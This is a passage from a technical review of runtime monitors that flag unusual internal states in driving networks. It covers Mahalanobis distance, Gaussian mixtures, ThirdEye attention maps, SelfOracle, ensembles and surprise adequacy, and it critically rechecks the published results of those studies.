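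Hashemi and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance caught slightly more CIFAR-10 errors than their own combined monitor, which uses clustered intervals. Without clusters, the distance caught 24.2% of the errors on familiar images, compared with 21.7% for the combined monitor. Its share fell to 20.1% with two clusters and 16.2% with three. Clustering has less to add because the covariance matrix already records how units vary together, and each added cluster leaves fewer states from which to estimate the matrix.

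Storage grows with the square of the number of units, because the matrix has an entry for every pair of units. *TrustMix* (2026) notes that the matrix is inverted only once per trained network, but each new state must still be multiplied by the full matrix.

The main risk is that the training states do not form the single ellipse that the formula assumes. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the length of the activation vector varies much more within and between classes than the fitted Gaussians imply, and that this worsens the score. It corrects for this by normalising the states first. Altering an input also may not move its state away from the training mean. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) used the distance to detect altered recordings of brain activity. It worked better than comparable methods on several alterations, but when a filter removed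 frequencies below 4 Hz, the AUROC fell below 0.33, which means that the altered recordings tended to look more normal than the unaltered ones.

### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture drops the assumption of a single ellipse. It adds up K bell curves, each with its own centre μₖ, variances σₖ² and weight πₖ, and uses the negative logarithm of the total density as the novelty score:

score(z) = −log Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, σₖ²)

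Here N is the Gaussian density, and the sum runs over the K curves. Surprise adequacy, a family of scores from software testing, includes similar density estimates.

If the mixture has one curve on each pair of training states in the example, the score is 1.6 for every training state and 11.3 for (1.2, 3.6). The mixture and the Mahalanobis distance both rate (1.2, 3.6) as rare, but they give conflicting results for (2.5, 2.5), which is halfway between the two pairs.

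| Method | State (1.2, 3.6) | State (2.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| On/off patterns, threshold 0 | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| On/off patterns, threshold 2.5, exact match | Rare | Ordinary |
| One box | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Two boxes | Rare | Rare |
| Gaussian intervals | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Gaussian intervals in two clusters, no violations allowed | Rare | Rare |
| Mahalanobis distance (1.4 in training) | 12.9 | 0 |
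| Mixture of two Gaussians (1.6 in training) | 11.3 | 7.5 |

The state (2.5, 2.5) is the most ordinary one possible under Mahalanobis distance, although no training state is near it. The methods with clusters score it as rare because it lies in the gap between clusters. Four training states are too few to show which result is right, since a fifth might have been in the middle. A real training set has many more states, but also many more dimensions in which gaps can appear.

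### Thousands of units

Computing the Mahalanobis distance for 1,024 units requires estimating a covariance matrix with 524,800 distinct entries. If there are fewer training states than units, the matrix has no inverse and the distance is undefined. With only slightly more states than units, the estimates are still poor. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) found that a model with a full covariance matrix for each class stopped improving at about 128 dimensions. A simpler model that ignored covariances between dimensions was better than one with a single matrix shared by all classes at detecting unfamiliar images that closely resembled the training data.

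Even with a perfectly estimated matrix, D² can miss an extreme value in a single unit when there are many dimensions. For Gaussian states, D² has a mean of d, the number of dimensions, and a standard deviation of √(2d). In 1,000 dimensions, the mean is therefore 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 45. A unit five standard deviations from its own mean adds only about 25 to D², which is well within the normal variation. In two dimensions, where the mean is 2, the same deviation would be obvious.

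Researchers therefore usually reduce the number of dimensions first. Advani and colleagues rescale each feature to the same variance and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the training states vary most. They keep 128 of these directions and fit a mixture of 32 to 64 Gaussians, each of which treats the dimensions as uncorrelated. For VAD's camera images, this reduces 1,024 numbers to 128, and the largest mixture needs only about 16,000 parameters.

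But PCA can discard the directions that show a state is rare. In the two-unit example, the direction in which A and B rise together accounts for 99% of the variance after rescaling. The new state, (1.2, 3.6), is almost exactly average along that direction. A rule that kept enough directions to account for 95% of the variance would keep only this one, and any density model fitted afterwards would score the new state as ordinary.

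*ReMaD* (2026) gives a reason for dropping directions with little variance. Many of a large network's features may be unused on a given task. These features barely vary, so the Mahalanobis distance magnifies any noise in them. Low variance alone does not show whether a direction is noise or reflects a regularity that held throughout training and has just broken.

### Choosing the layer and pooling the image

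The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of formula. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often detected unfamiliar images better than the last layer, and they combined the scores of all layers using weights learned from validation examples. In the test with house numbers, combining the layers raised the share of rejected images from 54.5% to 91.5%. *TrustMix* reports that a plain average over several layers also works better than the last layer in deeper networks.

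*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) found that the best learned weights depended on which unfamiliar images were used for validation. This is a drawback for a monitor that must handle surprises, because weights tuned on fog might work poorly for unfamiliar vehicles.

Driving studies also differ on which layer to monitor. Hashemi and colleagues used the last hidden layers of PolyYOLO because those had worked best in their earlier tests on classifiers. In work by Yatbaz and colleagues on detecting objects in lidar data, described in the survey by Schotschneider and colleagues, earlier layers revealed missed objects better than the final one. Henzinger and colleagues instead monitor several layers and accept an input only if it passes the check at every layer. On MNIST, this mostly added correct warnings, but in general each extra layer can also add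 false alarms.

A convolutional layer also has too many outputs to use directly, since each of its channels (the outputs that share one set of weights) has a value at every position in the image. Most monitors pool these values, often by averaging each channel over the whole image. Suppose a channel has the values 0, 0, 0 and 8 at four positions in one image and 2, 2, 2 and 2 in another. Both average 2, so a monitor that uses the average cannot distinguish one strong response from four weak ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that this difference helps identify unfamiliar images, because familiar ones are more likely to produce a few very strong responses within a channel.

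It also matters where the internal states are read. Advani and colleagues compared three ways of summarising LaneSegNet's internal states, using the same mixture method for each. Averaging each channel over the whole image and all the cameras gave an AUROC of 0.636 for predicting frames with large lane errors. Keeping the cameras separate and reading only the lower half of each image, where the road is, gave 0.679. The best result, 0.729, came from a later layer, where the network has combined the camera images into a map seen from above. There they averaged each channel separately over each quarter of the map. Because both the layer and the pooling changed in this last step, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

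### One summary or one per class

Suppose the first two training states in the example came from cars and the last two from vans. The network now labels an image a car, but its internal state is (3.5, 3.5). A single box around all four training states contains this state, so checking against that box raises no alarm. The monitor by Henzinger and colleagues checks only the boxes for the predicted class, so it raises an alarm. The score by Lee and colleagues would not raise one, because it uses the nearest class regardless of the network's prediction, and this state lies exactly on the mean for vans.

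Summarizing each class separately leaves less data for each one. With two cars and two vans, the deviations from the class means all lie on one line, so the shared covariance matrix has no inverse.

Many driving networks have no single class to condition on. DAVE-2 outputs a steering value, and a street scene may contain a car and a pedestrian at once. For PolyYOLO, Hashemi and colleagues replaced the class intervals they had used for classifiers with one interval per unit for all street scenes. A pedestrian affects only a small part of the image and appears in a different place each time, so most of the activations recorded under "pedestrian" would have nothing to do with pedestrians. A mixture model is a compromise, because its components can fit different kinds of scene without labels.

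### Which methods researchers use now

The 2025 survey by Schotschneider and colleagues lists 16 monitors for perception networks. Seven of them read activations, including monitors based on on/off patterns, boxes and Gaussian intervals. The most recent box monitor on the list, by Wu and colleagues (2024), works on object detection in the driving datasets KITTI and BDD100K, and Schotschneider and colleagues describe its run-time overhead as minimal. They also warn that reading internal activations often takes a lot of computing power. Some methods do need that much, but box monitors need little.

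Later work on boxes includes *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), which adds convolutional layers and replaces the yes-or-no answer with a graded score. The Mahalanobis distance is not in the survey's list, but it remains common in general research on unfamiliar images. In a 2026 study, Advani and colleagues used a Gaussian mixture on driving networks.

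Of the seven activation monitors in the survey, five target new classes or other OOD inputs and one targets corrupted data. Only the monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues directly targets perception errors, specifically objects that the network failed to detect.

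## Do uncommon attention maps come before crashes in simulation?

Most of the monitors described so far look for wrong labels on single images. With ThirdEye, Stocco and colleagues tried to predict something closer to an accident, a simulated car leaving the road within the next three seconds. They started from the idea that uncommon attention maps go with unexpected driving conditions. In *ADS Testing with Attention*, a dissertation based partly on the same experiment, Prazeres (2023) writes that an uncommon map may indicate an unexpected condition, which may then lead to a failure. A monitor could therefore be good at detecting unexpected conditions but poor at predicting when the car will crash.

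### Gradients instead of activations

An attention map has one value for each pixel value in the image. It measures how much the steering output would change if that pixel changed slightly. If f is the network and x the image, the map is the gradient

h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x

A gradient is different from an activation. For example, suppose a unit receives two pixels, a and b, and outputs 2a − b if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its activation is 1 for the pixels (1, 1) and 5 for (3, 1), but its gradient is (2, −1) in both cases. If the activation never exceeded 2 in training, a box monitor would flag the second image, but a gradient monitor would detect nothing new. For the pixels (1, 3), the unit outputs zero and the gradient becomes (0, 0).

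In a network made entirely of such units, the gradient depends only on the weights and on which units are active. Two images with the same on/off pattern therefore have the same map, so a map that never occurred in training must come from a pattern that never occurred there either. Different patterns can produce similar maps, however, so a new pattern does not always produce a new map. Attention maps are therefore closer to the on/off patterns of Cheng and colleagues than to boxes or Mahalanobis distances.

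A gradient has the advantage, as a warning signal, of leaving out anything that doesn't affect the steering, such as an extreme activation that the next layer multiplies by zero. But it measures only influence on the steering, and a network can respond to the right pixels and still steer the wrong way.

Results for ThirdEye are only indirect evidence about rare internal states. Stocco and colleagues did not compare it with a monitor that reads activations. They thought such methods were generally too slow for a moving car and too hard to add to a finished network, and left the comparison with other internal monitors to future work.

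### Three ways to score a map

The raw gradient can change sharply between two nearly identical images. ThirdEye therefore uses SmoothGrad, a method that makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise εᵢ to each, and averages their maps:

ĥ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ h(x + εᵢ)

Stocco and colleagues used 20 copies and a noise level of 20%. They then tried three ways of reducing each map to a single number.

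The average score is the mean value of the map. The change score is meant to detect maps that vary a lot from one frame to the next. The reconstruction score uses a variational autoencoder, a network that here compresses each map to two numbers and then reconstructs the map from them. It was trained on maps from nominal driving, so it should reconstruct unusual maps badly. The score is the mean squared difference between the map and its reconstruction. This is the most direct measure of how uncommon a map is, since the other two scores can be normal for a map with a very unusual layout.

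The printed formula for the change score does not properly measure how much the attention map changes. It subtracts the previous map from the current one, pixel by pixel, and averages the signed differences. Increases and decreases cancel, so the score equals the change in the map's mean value. Suppose a four-pixel map goes from (8, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 8) because the steering now depends on the right edge of the road instead of the left. The formula gives a score of zero despite this large shift, while averaging the absolute differences would give 4.

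Signed differences would also conflict with the distribution that Stocco and colleagues later fit to the scores, which allows only positive values. They write that all the scores are strictly positive, but the mean value of a map must sometimes fall, which would make the signed difference negative. The code may take absolute values. They gave the same signed formula in their conference slides, so a misprint in the paper alone does not explain the discrepancy. The README of the replication package, *ASE 2022* by Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, identifies the script for the change score but does not give a formula.

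The direction of the average score is just as puzzling. Stocco and colleagues expect attention maps to become dimmer and more scattered during bad driving, and write that a fall in the scores indicates danger. But ThirdEye raises an alarm when a score is unusually high. A dimmer map would have a lower average and set off no alarm, yet alarms based on the average score preceded 89% of failures.

One possible explanation is that the software rescales each map so that its brightest pixel is 1. For example, a concentrated map, (8, 0, 0, 0), has a raw average of 2, while a dimmer, scattered one, (2, 2, 1, 1), has a raw average of 1.5. After rescaling, they become (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5), with averages of 0.25 and 0.75. The scattered map now has the higher score, so the alarm works as intended. If the maps were rescaled, the average score measures how widely the influence is spread instead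 of how strong it is. The published description does not mention rescaling, so this explanation is a guess.

### From scores to alarms

ThirdEye groups the scores into short, non-overlapping windows and keeps either the maximum or the mean of each. The maximum responds to a single spike, which the mean smooths out.

Stocco and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of a Gamma distribution fitted to the window scores from nominal driving. The Gamma distribution is a skewed distribution over positive numbers, with a shape parameter κ and a scale parameter θ. If κ is 4 and θ is 0.5, for example, the mean score is 2 and the threshold is about 3.9. If the curve fits well, 5% of nominal windows will set off a false alarm, or about one every 20 seconds with one-second windows.

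The choice of a Gamma curve comes from SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that also uses a reconstruction error. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) justify it in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* by assuming that the error on each pixel follows a bell curve, so that the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a Gamma curve. That argument could apply to ThirdEye's reconstruction score, but not to its average or change scores, which contain no squared errors. For those scores, the Gamma curve is only a convenient choice, so the true false-alarm rate may differ from 5%.

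### Seventy-one laps in the Udacity simulator

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye on a version of DAVE-2 trained in the Udacity simulator, where a car follows a closed track at 30 mph. The simulator lets the network's mistakes affect what happens next, unlike the recordings used by Advani and colleagues. It also marks every frame in which the car is off the track, so nobody has to judge whether a steering angle was wrong.

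The network was trained in sunny weather and then drove 51 laps in other conditions. In 21 of them the changes were extreme, such as night, fog or snow, sometimes in combination, and altered the lighting of the whole scene as well as adding rain or snow. The other 30 laps were milder. They kept the normal lighting and added rain, fog or snow, with one lap at each of ten intensities for each type of weather.

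Deliberately faulted versions of DAVE-2 drove another 20 laps in sunny weather. The faults came from DeepCrime, a tool that imitates mistakes developers make when they build and train networks. The README lists 18 faulted models, so either some drove more than one lap or the list is incomplete. In eight, DeepCrime changed the function that turns a unit's weighted sum into its activation. In others, it mislabelled 12.5% or 25% of the training data, or altered a training setting. Stocco and colleagues left out models that failed from the start of a lap.

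The 71 laps contained 349 failures, about two-thirds of them by faulted models. For each failure, Stocco and colleagues checked for an alarm in a one-second window placed one, two and then three seconds before the car left the track. At 30 mph, a car covers about 40 metres in three seconds. They set the alarm thresholds using three more laps, driven in sunny weather by the original, fault-free network.

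### What SelfOracle adds to the comparison

SelfOracle applies the same kind of autoencoder to camera images instead of attention maps. It learns to rebuild images from nominal driving and scores each new image by its reconstruction error. It has no access to the driving network and is connected to it only through the training data. In one example from Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, the error was low in sunshine and rose moderately in light rain, when the car no longer followed the centre of the road. In heavy rain at night, the error passed the threshold and the car drove off the road.

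In its own test of 72 simulations, SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in nominal driving. Stocco and colleagues used it as the baseline for ThirdEye. Both monitors compress their input to two numbers and use squared error as the reconstruction score, so comparing them is close to a controlled test of attention maps against camera images.

They ranked the monitors by F3, which combines precision P and recall R:

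F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

F3 gives recall much more weight than precision. A monitor with 50% precision and 100% recall has an F3 of 91, while one with 100% precision and 50% recall has an F3 of 53. Stocco and colleagues justify this weighting by arguing that a missed failure is much worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable for a single event, but a monitor can then get a high F3 even when most of its alarms are false.

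The averages over all conditions and warning times, using the maximum of each window, were as follows.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, average score | 55% | 89% | 83 |
| ThirdEye, change score | 44% | 99% | 85 |
| ThirdEye, reconstruction score | 44% | 96% | 85 |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 86% | 57 |

Using the mean of each window instead of the maximum lowered ThirdEye's F3 to between 47 and 61. Stocco and colleagues chose the maximum because it did better on these same failures, so the figures in the table are probably somewhat optimistic. They chose between the mean and the maximum for SelfOracle in the same way.

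The difference in average recall comes mostly from the faulted models, for which the attention maps' reconstruction score had a recall of 100% and SelfOracle 74%. In extreme weather, the reconstruction score had a recall of 89% and SelfOracle 87%. In mild weather, both had 98%.

The results for faulted models fit the argument for monitoring a network's internal calculations. A faulted model driving in sunshine receives ordinary images until it steers badly enough to change the view. In one such case, the car missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. The change score spiked a few seconds before the car left the track, while SelfOracle's error passed its threshold only afterwards. SelfOracle's recall for faulted models was 97% one second before failure but 54% three seconds before. The change score's recall was 100% at both times.

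### A printed F3 that does not fit

ThirdEye's advantage over SelfOracle in the published averages depends heavily on one number. The last column below shows F3 calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Laps | Monitor | Precision | Recall | Printed F3 | F3 by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | Change score | 30% | 100% | 80 | 81 |
| Extreme weather | SelfOracle | 23% | 87% | 33 | 68 |
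| Mild weather | Change score | 34% | 96% | 80 | 81 |
| Mild weather | SelfOracle | 23% | 98% | 69 | 74 |
| Faulted models | Change score | 69% | 100% | 96 | 96 |
| Faulted models | SelfOracle | 48% | 74% | 69 | 70 |

Stocco and colleagues averaged their results over conditions, so some mismatch is normal between the F3 they report and the F3 computed from their average precision and recall. The gap is 35 points for SelfOracle in extreme weather, but no more than about seven elsewhere in these averages. Averaging could produce a 35-point gap only if almost no alarms were false on about a quarter of the laps and almost all were false on the others.

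A copying error seems more likely. SelfOracle's F3 values for extreme weather are 33, 32 and 33 at one, two and three seconds, whether the monitor uses the maximum or the mean of each window. But with the mean, precision falls from 23% to 17% and recall from 87% to 71%, which should have lowered the F3. The conference slides repeat the overall average of 57. The README has no results that could settle the question, and the driving data are available only on request.

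Replacing the 33 with 68 raises SelfOracle's overall F3 from 57 to about 69. The change score would still be ahead, but by 16 points instead of 28. Stocco and colleagues report that it improves on SelfOracle by 49% overall and by 142% in extreme weather. The correction reduces those figures to about 24% and 18%.

### Coming failures or changed conditions?

The precision figures are also hard to interpret, because Stocco and colleagues describe the false-positive count in two ways. They describe the metrics as taking false positives from nominal laps, but in the results they write that precision was measured in anomalous conditions and that this is why it is below 95%. That explanation is wrong in any case, because the 95th-percentile threshold is meant to fix the false-positive rate at 5%, which does not make precision 95%. A diagram in the slides suggests a third procedure, with a "nominal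 window" next to the window before a failure.

A rough calculation suggests that the false alarms came from the nominal laps. The weather laps had about 2.3 failures each, and the faulted-model laps about 11.5. Combined with the change score's precision and recall, these rates give about five false alarms per lap in extreme weather, four in mild weather and five with faulted models. For SelfOracle, the figures are seven, eight and nine. The counts vary little across very different conditions, as one would expect if the false alarms came from nominal laps each time rather than from the laps with snow or faulted models. The calculation assumes that failures were spread evenly over the weather laps, so it is suggestive at best.

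If the false alarms did come from nominal laps, the test could not distinguish a failure predictor from a snow detector. Suppose a device raises an alarm every second of a snowy lap that contains two failures, and gives five false alarms on a sunny lap. If only the sunny lap's false alarms count, the device has 100% recall, 29% precision (2 in 7) and an F3 of 80, which are almost exactly the change score's results in extreme weather. If the snowy lap lasts 200 seconds and every alarm in it counts, only two of the 200 alarms precede a failure, so precision falls to 1% and the F3 to 9.

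The published figures cannot rule out that ThirdEye only detects snow, though they do not show that it does. Stocco and colleagues treat the steady recall at one, two and three seconds as a strength, but a score that was high for the whole lap would produce the same result.

A more serious problem is that Stocco and colleagues set the threshold on maps from the healthy network, then applied it to maps from faulted networks with different weights and sometimes different activation functions. Such changes can alter every gradient, even where the faulted model drives well, so an alarm could mean only that the network has changed. They explain the steady recall by saying that the faulted models always have a fairly high level of internal uncertainty, which is close to saying that the score is high throughout the lap.

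A real car would have no fault-free copy of its network from which to set the threshold. Engineers would fit the Gamma curve to maps from the installed network, including any faults it had. A constant difference between faulty and healthy maps would then raise the threshold along with the scores, so the monitor could no longer use that difference to detect anything. A fair test of ThirdEye would set each faulted model's threshold from that model's own uneventful driving. For weather, it would compare the seconds before a failure with uneventful seconds in the same lap, so that both had the same amount of snow.

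### Dropout and ensembles on the same laps

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) used these laps to test two methods that measure how much a network's steering varies when the network changes slightly. The paper shares two authors with ThirdEye.

The first, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off a random share of the units and calculates the steering value, then repeats this with other random selections. Grewal and colleagues tried dropout rates from 5% to 35% and up to 128 repetitions. The second, a deep ensemble, trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. In both methods, the score is the variance of the N steering values:

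u(x) = (1/N) Σₙ (fₙ(x) − f̄(x))²

Here fₙ(x) is the steering value from the nth network or repetition, and f̄(x) is their mean. Five networks that output 2°, 2°, 3°, 3° and 2° have a variance of 0.24. If they output 10°, −4°, 3°, 12° and −6°, the variance is 52. The hope is that networks trained on the same images will agree on similar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Both methods measure disagreement between outputs rather than comparing an internal state with past states, so their success would not by itself support using rare states as a warning.

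Grewal and colleagues also reran SelfOracle and ThirdEye's change score with two changes to the procedure. First, they calculated the actual frame rate of each lap. Earlier tests had treated every 15 frames as one second, although different computers had recorded the laps at different frame rates. At 30 frames a second, a warning counted as three seconds ahead would come only 1.5 seconds before the failure. Second, they tried five thresholds, from the 95th percentile to the 99.999th, and reported each monitor at its best one.

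| Monitor | Threshold percentile | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 repetitions | 99th | 37% | 92% | 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 99.9th | 78% | 94% | 90 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 99.9th | 79% | 96% | 92 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 99.9th | 96% | 94% | 94 |
| SelfOracle | 99th | 60% | 79% | 75 |
| ThirdEye, change score | 95th | 24% | 88% | 66 |

SelfOracle now ranked above ThirdEye. In extreme weather, its F3 was 92, compared with the 33 published in 2022, while ThirdEye's fell from 80 to 66. In mild weather, SelfOracle scored 76 and ThirdEye 47. ThirdEye remained ahead only for faulted models, 84 to 57.

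The corrected windows do not account for all of this reversal. The two monitors now also used different thresholds, and a stricter threshold generally raises precision by reducing false alarms. ThirdEye did best at the lowest threshold tried, so an even lower one might have improved its F3. The number of failures also fell from 349 to 265, without explanation. Grewal and colleagues acknowledge that the new windows changed the size of the earlier results, but they do not discuss the change in ranking. Even so, it is hard to maintain that attention maps predict weather-related failures better than camera images do. Attention maps kept their advantage only for faulted models, where the healthy network's threshold makes the result hardest to interpret.

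The new figures contain some evidence that the monitors respond to approaching failures. In mild weather, ThirdEye's recall rose from 62% three seconds before failure to 75% at two seconds and 87% at one. The intensity of rain, fog or snow was constant within each of these laps, so a monitor that detected only weather should have been equally likely to sound an alarm at all three times. In extreme weather, recall stayed between 93% and 95%, as it would if the alarm sounded almost continuously.

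In mild weather, recall also rose for methods that don't use attention maps. Over the same two seconds, SelfOracle's recall went from 62% to 98%, and the 50-network ensemble's from 70% to 100%. SelfOracle uses only camera images, so its rise must come from the view, perhaps because the car was already drifting away from the centre of the lane. The same drift could explain ThirdEye's rise. If so, simply measuring the car's position in the lane might give much of the same warning.

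Grewal and colleagues report that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms. This is roughly true of the 50-network ensemble, which had a precision of 100% in extreme weather and 98% for faulted models, but not of the five-network ensemble, which had a precision of 42% in extreme weather. As in the 2022 study, Grewal and colleagues write both that false positives came from nominal laps and that precision was measured in anomalous conditions. High precision may therefore mean only that the ensemble raised few alarms on nominal laps in sunshine.

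It is also unclear whether the ensembles detected faults in the network that was driving. Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for the ensembles and used existing sets of simulated laps, so the ensembles appear to have scored images recorded while a faulted model drove, without access to that model. If so, they reached an F3 of 93 to 95 on those laps by detecting unusual camera views, and inspecting the faulty network was unnecessary. That would weaken the best argument for ThirdEye. Three seconds before failure, the ensembles' recall was 81% to 87%, while SelfOracle's was 41%, so healthy networks may be better than an autoencoder at detecting that a car is badly placed.

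ThirdEye was also the slowest monitor. On a desktop processor, without the graphics card, the five-network ensemble took 2.5 milliseconds per image, SelfOracle 12.8, dropout with 32 repetitions 13.6, and the 50-network ensemble 17.7. Grewal and colleagues report that ThirdEye was 105 times slower than deep ensembles. If they mean the five-network version, ThirdEye took about 260 milliseconds per image, or roughly four images a second, while the original DAVE-2 processed 30. Most of that time goes into computing the maps, since SmoothGrad needs a gradient for each of its 20 noisy copies. Reading activations requires no gradients, and the box monitor by Henzinger and colleagues checked about 5,000 small images a second on a laptop. Stocco and colleagues had expected attention maps to take less computation than activations, which was partly why they preferred the maps.

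## Does rarity track perception errors on recorded data?

Recorded data comes with the correct steering angle or the correct label for each pixel, so researchers can compare each image's novelty score with the network's error on that image. They cannot tell from this data whether a car would have left the road, but the comparison tests rare states more directly than the simulator experiments do. One of the best-known studies of driving networks did not make this comparison.

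### Surprise adequacy

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) sought a better way to choose test images. Their score, surprise adequacy, measures how far the internal state for a new image lies from the states for the training images. They argued that a test set should range from familiar images to surprising ones, but exclude images too strange to be relevant. They intended testers to use high scores to pick images to examine, but a monitor can also use the score to measure novelty.

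The likelihood-based form puts a small Gaussian curve around every training state and averages the heights of all the curves at the new state. If α(x) is the internal state for image x, and x₁ to xₙ are the training images, then

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

Here K is the Gaussian curve, so this is a Gaussian mixture with one curve per training image. In the earlier two-unit example, the training states were (1, 1.2), (2, 1.8), (3, 3.2) and (4, 3.8). If each curve has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction, the score is about 1.8 for every training state and 8.3 for the odd combination (1.2, 3.6). Scoring is slow because each new state has to be compared with all the training states.

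The distance-based form needs classes. It finds the training state a that is nearest to the new state among those with the same predicted class, then the state b that is nearest to a in any other class:

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(a)‖ / ‖α(a) − α(b)‖

Suppose again that the first two training states are cars and the last two are vans, and that the network labels the state (3.5, 3.5) a car. The nearest car state is (2, 1.8), at a distance of 2.27, and the van state nearest to that car state is 1.72 from it, so the score is 1.32. If the network had labelled the same state a van, the score would have been at most 0.34. So this score, like a separate box for each class, can detect a state that is unusual only for its label.

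Kim and colleagues used only the likelihood-based form on steering networks because a steering angle has no classes. *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023) extended the tests and added a form based on the Mahalanobis distance. The printed formula omits the inverse of the covariance matrix, but this is probably a misprint because the paper's estimate of computing time includes the inversion.

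In 2023, Kim and colleagues sorted the test images of five standard datasets by surprise and found that image classifiers were less accurate on the more surprising ones. Results were less consistent for adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. The 2018 tests included one such attack on a network that reads handwritten digits. The likelihood-based score from the last hidden layer separated altered from unaltered images with an AUROC of only 0.38, worse than guessing, while the score from any of the three earlier layers reached at least 0.99.

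In the 2023 tests of the same attack, the score's performance depended heavily on which units were included. With all 128 units of the last hidden layer, the AUROC was 0.69. Leaving out the eight units that varied least reduced it to 0.34, and leaving out nine more raised it to 0.64.

### DAVE-2 and Chauffeur on altered images

Both studies tested two steering networks trained on Udacity's recordings of real driving, which have 101,396 training images and 5,614 test images. One was a version of DAVE-2, and the other was Chauffeur, which combines a convolutional network with one that uses information from earlier frames. Their mean squared steering errors on the original test images were 0.09 and 0.10.

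For DAVE-2, a tool called DeepXplore made the surprising images by altering an image until three versions of the network, all trained on the same data, disagreed about the steering. It changed the lighting, added one black rectangle, or added several. For Chauffeur, Kim and colleagues used Tian and colleagues' DeepTest to shift, stretch, shear, rotate and blur images and to change their contrast and brightness. The public version of DeepTest could not yet add fog or rain.

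Kim and colleagues then showed a few images with low, medium and high surprise. The more surprising Chauffeur images were harder for a person to recognise. Some surprising DAVE-2 images were hardly distorted but had a brownish tinge, which they thought was rare in the training set. These examples suggest that the score responds to unfamiliar images, but the network may still steer well on an image that looks bad to a person.

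Neither study reports how strongly surprise correlated with steering error. The omission is unexpected, because the test images came with true steering angles, and the 2023 study did calculate the rank correlation between two forms of surprise on these networks. Likelihood-based and Mahalanobis scores had a correlation of 0.73 for DAVE-2 and 0.88 for Chauffeur. The 2023 paper claims that surprise can reliably predict whether a network behaves correctly, but its evidence comes from the classifiers it tested.

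The published numbers allow a rough comparison between groups of images. Kim and colleagues divided the range of surprise scores into 1,000 buckets and counted the share that contained at least one image. In 2023, adding 2,100 altered images to DAVE-2's test set raised this share from 38.8% to 61.0%, which means that many altered images fell into buckets containing no original images. DAVE-2's steering error was higher on the altered images, at 0.15 for those altered with one rectangle, 0.13 for those with several and 0.25 for those with changed lighting.

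The altered images were therefore more surprising and harder to steer by. However, DeepXplore made them by searching for images on which the three networks disagreed. At most one of several conflicting steering values can be right, so some of the extra error comes from this method.

In the 2018 study, the images with several rectangles had an error of just 0.096 and were the only group that filled no new buckets. This fits the idea that surprise and error are correlated. But Kim and colleagues added that group after the images with one rectangle, which may already have filled the same buckets.

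Both studies also retrained DAVE-2 on 100 altered images to test whether surprise could help select images for retraining. The error fell sharply regardless of the images' range of surprise. In 2018, Kim and colleagues concluded that surprise could guide retraining, but by 2023 they had found the gains from using it small and inconsistent and warned against relying on it alone.

### Segmentation errors at Hyundai

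A study with Hyundai provides the missing comparison, though for a different task. In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Ju and colleagues (2020) tested a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road or vehicle. They used video frames from a car's fisheye cameras, all labelled by hand, with 16,549 for training and 2,186 for testing.

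The network computes its features on a grid of 64 by 42 cells and then enlarges the result to 512 by 336 pixels. Kim and colleagues enlarged the features instead, which gave each pixel its own internal state. For each class, they summarized the training states of 10,000 sampled pixels. For a new image, they sampled 1,000 pixels from each class the network had predicted and averaged their surprise. This gave one score per class per image and required no human labels.

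They measured segmentation quality by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that both the network and the human labeller assign to a class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. Perfect agreement gives 1 and no overlap gives 0. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between surprise and IoU, which is −1 if IoU always falls as surprise rises and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

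| Class | Images | Likelihood-based surprise | Mahalanobis surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2,186 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Vehicles | 972 | −0.64 | −0.56 |
| Road markers | 1,022 | −0.59 | −0.61 |
| Lanes | 2,169 | −0.50 | −0.46 |
| Void | 1,058 | −0.21 | −0.22 |

The void class covered everything outside the road. Kim and colleagues had expected a weak result there because such areas have no consistent features.

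A correlation of −0.6 is substantial, but a warning based on surprise would still miss many errors. If surprise and IoU jointly followed a normal distribution, flagging the most surprising tenth of images would catch about 40% of the tenth with the lowest IoU. The AUROC for identifying that lowest tenth would be about 0.83. Kim and colleagues report neither figure, and the real distribution may have a different shape.

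Object size may explain part of the correlation. If the network misses the outermost pixels on every side of a vehicle, the IoU is 0.96 for a vehicle of 100 by 100 pixels but only 0.64 for one of 10 by 10. The small vehicle may also have more unusual internal states, because enlarging the features can blend those of the vehicle with those of the road around it. Surprise and low IoU would then occur together even if both outlines were off by the same number of pixels. However, size is unlikely to explain the result for the road, which appeared in every test image and had the strongest correlation.

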